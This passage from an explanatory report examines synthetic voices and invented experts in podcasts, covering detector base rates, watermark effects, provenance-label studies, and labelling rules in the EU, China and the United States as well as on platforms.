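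Watermarks can make detectors less accurate. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) tested a commercial detector that wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine English speech as synthetic, and 13% when the same speech carried one common watermark. The detector had probably learned to associate the watermark with synthetic voices. The test used only 100 recordings per watermark, so the exact increase is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a company should check for known watermarks separately and not let a general detector treat any watermark as proof that speech is fake.

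### How many flagged episodes are synthetic

Like human listeners, detectors can raise many false alarms when synthetic audio is uncommon. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 episodes, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic episodes (its sensitivity) and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 900.

Synthetic episodes flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

Human episodes flagged: 0.05 × 900 = 45

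Share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 45) = 68%

The detector flags 140 episodes, and nearly a third of them have human voices. The table shows how these figures change when synthetic audio is rarer or detection is less accurate.

| 1,000 episodes | Flagged | Synthetic among those flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic, 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 140 | 95 | 68% |
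| 10 synthetic, same detector | 59 | 9 or 10 | 16% |
| 100 synthetic, 89% caught, 11% false alarms | 188 | 89 | 47% |
| 100 synthetic, judged as well as the players in Müller and Choong's game did | 394 | 71 | 18% |

The 89% row shows roughly how the best commercial detector in the 2024 test would perform if it made both kinds of mistake equally often. Its overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether it did.

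These numbers are a good reason not to label an episode as AI-generated just because a detector flagged it. In the first row, 45 people would have their own voices labelled as synthetic. The platform could instead ask producers of flagged episodes for the original recordings, which would be manageable for 140 episodes but expensive for millions.

Watermarks have nearly the opposite weakness. Suppose half of the 100 synthetic episodes carry a watermark, and the software finds every mark but also wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of unmarked episodes. It would flag about 51 episodes, 50 of them correctly, but miss the other 50 synthetic ones. Those would probably include most of the fraudulent episodes, because fraudsters have a strong reason to choose tools that don't mark their output.

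### Does provenance information help people?

The most relevant experiment used pictures and video. In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often lowered trust in deceptive posts, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined material from several sources.

However, incomplete or invalid credentials led some participants to disbelieve honest posts. People tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the reliability of the content. This is worrying for podcasts, because editing in a program that doesn't support C2PA can easily leave an honest episode with an incomplete or invalid record. An app that displayed "invalid credentials" might do more harm than one that displayed nothing.

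People also have to notice the information. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) describes interviews with 28 sighted and blind people about signs that content is AI-generated. Both groups often overlooked the labels platforms put in menus, and relied more on titles and comments. For a podcast, this suggests putting "AI-generated" in the episode title, where a screen reader will also read it aloud.

Little evidence so far supports the use of reassuring labels. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's study, a "verified source" label had no reliable effect on how well listeners detected fakes. These studies did not measure whether credentials help podcast listeners believe true claims and reject false ones.

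### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio and to offer a way to detect them. An amendment gave companies until 2 December 2026 to meet this requirement for systems already on the market.

Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as content that resembles "existing" people, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so an invented cardiologist with a realistic voice would probably count, even if the producer did not mean to deceive anyone. The Commission gives the example of AI-generated audio that clones a newspaper podcast's regular presenters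 and has them discuss the news with a guest.

People must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools, so a watermark is not enough. A notice that listeners can easily miss, such as one in the terms of use, is also not enough. When people are likely to join partway through, the Commission expects producers to repeat the notice where possible.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June, gives more practical detail. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. The code's measures include signed and time-stamped metadata and machine-readable marks such as watermarks, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

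Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code combines several methods because no single one meets all of the Act's requirements. Garina adds that the code does not yet treat forensic detection as reliable enough, which is consistent with the detector tests.

For audio deepfakes, the code calls for a short, plain-language disclaimer at the beginning. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that longer programmes also need repeated reminders. According to Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI*, the disclaimer could also be a tone or an "earcon", a short sound with a fixed meaning. A tone is less intrusive than a sentence, but listeners must first learn what it means. The EU has designed visual icons, and an audio one is still to come.

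The rules leave several gaps:

- The duty to disclose deepfakes covers professional use, so someone who makes a programme for a friend generally has no obligation to label it. Garina notes that the draft guidelines might still cover an individual who publishes a deepfake on a matter of public interest.
- The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks in files that other people upload, although the largest platforms have separate duties to reduce the risks of deceptive content.
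- The disclosure has to reveal that AI generated the voice. It does not have to reveal that the doctor is invented or that the claim is false, though misleading advertising may break consumer law.

The Act also treats audio more strictly than text. A magazine can publish an AI-written article about health without a label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. If a synthetic voice reads the article aloud and listeners would take it for a real person, the magazine has to disclose that the voice is synthetic. This makes sense if the concern is who seems to be speaking, but it means that a recording may carry a warning even when its content has been carefully checked.

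Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. These fines are a serious threat to a company with an office and financial accounts, such as the Lithuanian seller of health apps behind the fake-doctor advertisements, but much less of one to an anonymous account outside Europe.

### Rules in China and the United States

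China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require both a label that people can perceive and one in the file's metadata. For audio, the perceptible label can be a spoken notice or rhythmic signal at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle, or a prominent notice on the screen. The accompanying national standard specifies the rhythm as short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

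Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata label and, if they find one, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata label but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly synthetic. If only other traces suggest AI, the platform labels it as suspected synthetic content. These categories are a sensible way to present uncertain evidence, and the rules give platforms a clearer duty than Article 50 does.

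The measures also let a service supply a file without the perceptible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, an exception that matters for podcasts. The service must then keep records for at least six months, which could help investigators but not a listener at the time.

Rules in the United States are more piecemeal. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated phone calls, so callers generally need consent to use them. That decision doesn't cover podcasts.

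The Federal Trade Commission's guides on endorsements are more relevant to synthetic experts, although they concern advertising and are not specific to AI. Anyone an advertisement presents as an expert must have the relevant qualifications. The 2023 version also covers endorsers who only appear to be real people. An advertiser who invents a dermatologist could therefore conflict with the guides even if it correctly labels the voice as synthetic.

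State laws differ in what they require people to disclose:

| Law | Main requirement | Limit for synthetic experts in audio |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act, with a start date of 2 August 2026 | Large AI providers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | A hidden mark tells ordinary listeners nothing |
| California's AB 489, from January 2026 | AI systems may not use titles or phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence | Covers health professions only |
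| New York's law on synthetic performers, from June 2026 | Advertisers must disclose AI-generated performers who look or sound human | Exempts audio advertisements |

AB 489 is unusual because it directly addresses false credentials. A chatbot or podcast host that disclosed it was AI but called itself a doctor could comply with a labelling law and still violate AB 489. Under New York's exemption, a synthetic pharmacist in a video advertisement may need a disclosure, while the same voice in a podcast advertisement does not.

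### Podcast platforms

Apple's guidelines for podcasters require a prominent disclosure, in both the audio and the metadata, when AI generates a material part of a programme's audio. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content and adds a more prominent label on sensitive subjects such as health. Spotify's September 2025 policies on voice clones and AI credits covered music and left podcasts under its general rules against deceptive content.

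These policies rely heavily on producers telling the truth. Maldita.es found more than 1,000 YouTube channels with AI-generated doctors despite the platform's disclosure rule. That count doesn't show how many of the channels had labelled their videos, or how many others YouTube had removed, so it can't measure how well the policy works. Outside auditors could test the policy by uploading harmless synthetic programmes, some declared as synthetic and some not, and recording which ones the platform labels.

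### Checking the speaker

Provenance tools are more useful when they identify who is responsible for a recording. A hospital could sign its genuine podcasts, for example, and tell patients where to find them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends concentrating on important material like this, because credentials can raise confidence in verified recordings even if they never cover everything else. But a hospital's signature is useful because people have reason to trust the hospital, and a supplement company could sign its recordings just as securely.

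The Commission interprets Article 50's marking duty as covering how someone made the content, not who made it, and wants companies to avoid processing information about the creator to meet it. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it means that the marks will not verify identity or qualifications, which have to be checked in other ways.

Checking a professional register can expose an invented doctor such as "Dr Anna Kowalska", but not a clone of a real one such as Divya Perumal. A better check for a suspected clone is to look for the recording on the doctor's own website or official channel.

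A platform can also check a professional's licence. YouTube lets licensed doctors, nurses and some other health professionals apply for a label that identifies them as licensed. Viewers then don't have to search a register themselves, but a real licence doesn't guarantee good advice, and someone else can take over the account.

The usefulness of a verification mark also depends on what the platform checks. In November 2022, somebody bought a check mark on Twitter for $8, posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The check mark had previously meant that Twitter had confirmed an account's identity, and many users did not yet know that this had changed.

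Evidence on how people respond to verified accounts is fairly reassuring. In 2019, Tavish Vaidya and colleagues reported two studies, with 2,789 participants in total, in which a verified badge on an unfamiliar Twitter account did not significantly affect people's willingness to share a tweet or act on it. Most participants seemed to understand that a verified identity does not make a statement true, whereas people in Feng's experiment often confused the two. A "licensed doctor" badge might have a larger effect because it indicates expertise as well as identity.

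Some evidence also supports teaching people to investigate a source. In 2022, Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons with 499 American high school students. The lessons taught students to leave an unfamiliar website and find out what others said about it. Students who took them improved more at judging credibility than students in ordinary classes did. The same habit should work for an unfamiliar podcast guest.

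In experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in 2023, people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned poor sources. A listener who looks up a supplement may likewise find more pages from its sellers. Looking up the speaker on an official register instead avoids this problem, but the evidence for registers comes mostly from reporters who have exposed fakes, not from experiments with ordinary listeners.

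China has gone further by requiring platforms to review hosts' qualifications. Its 2022 code of conduct for online hosts says that people who discuss subjects such as medicine, law and finance must hold suitable qualifications, and it also covers AI-generated hosts. Since software can't hold a medical licence, a platform would presumably have to check the qualifications of whoever is responsible for the script.
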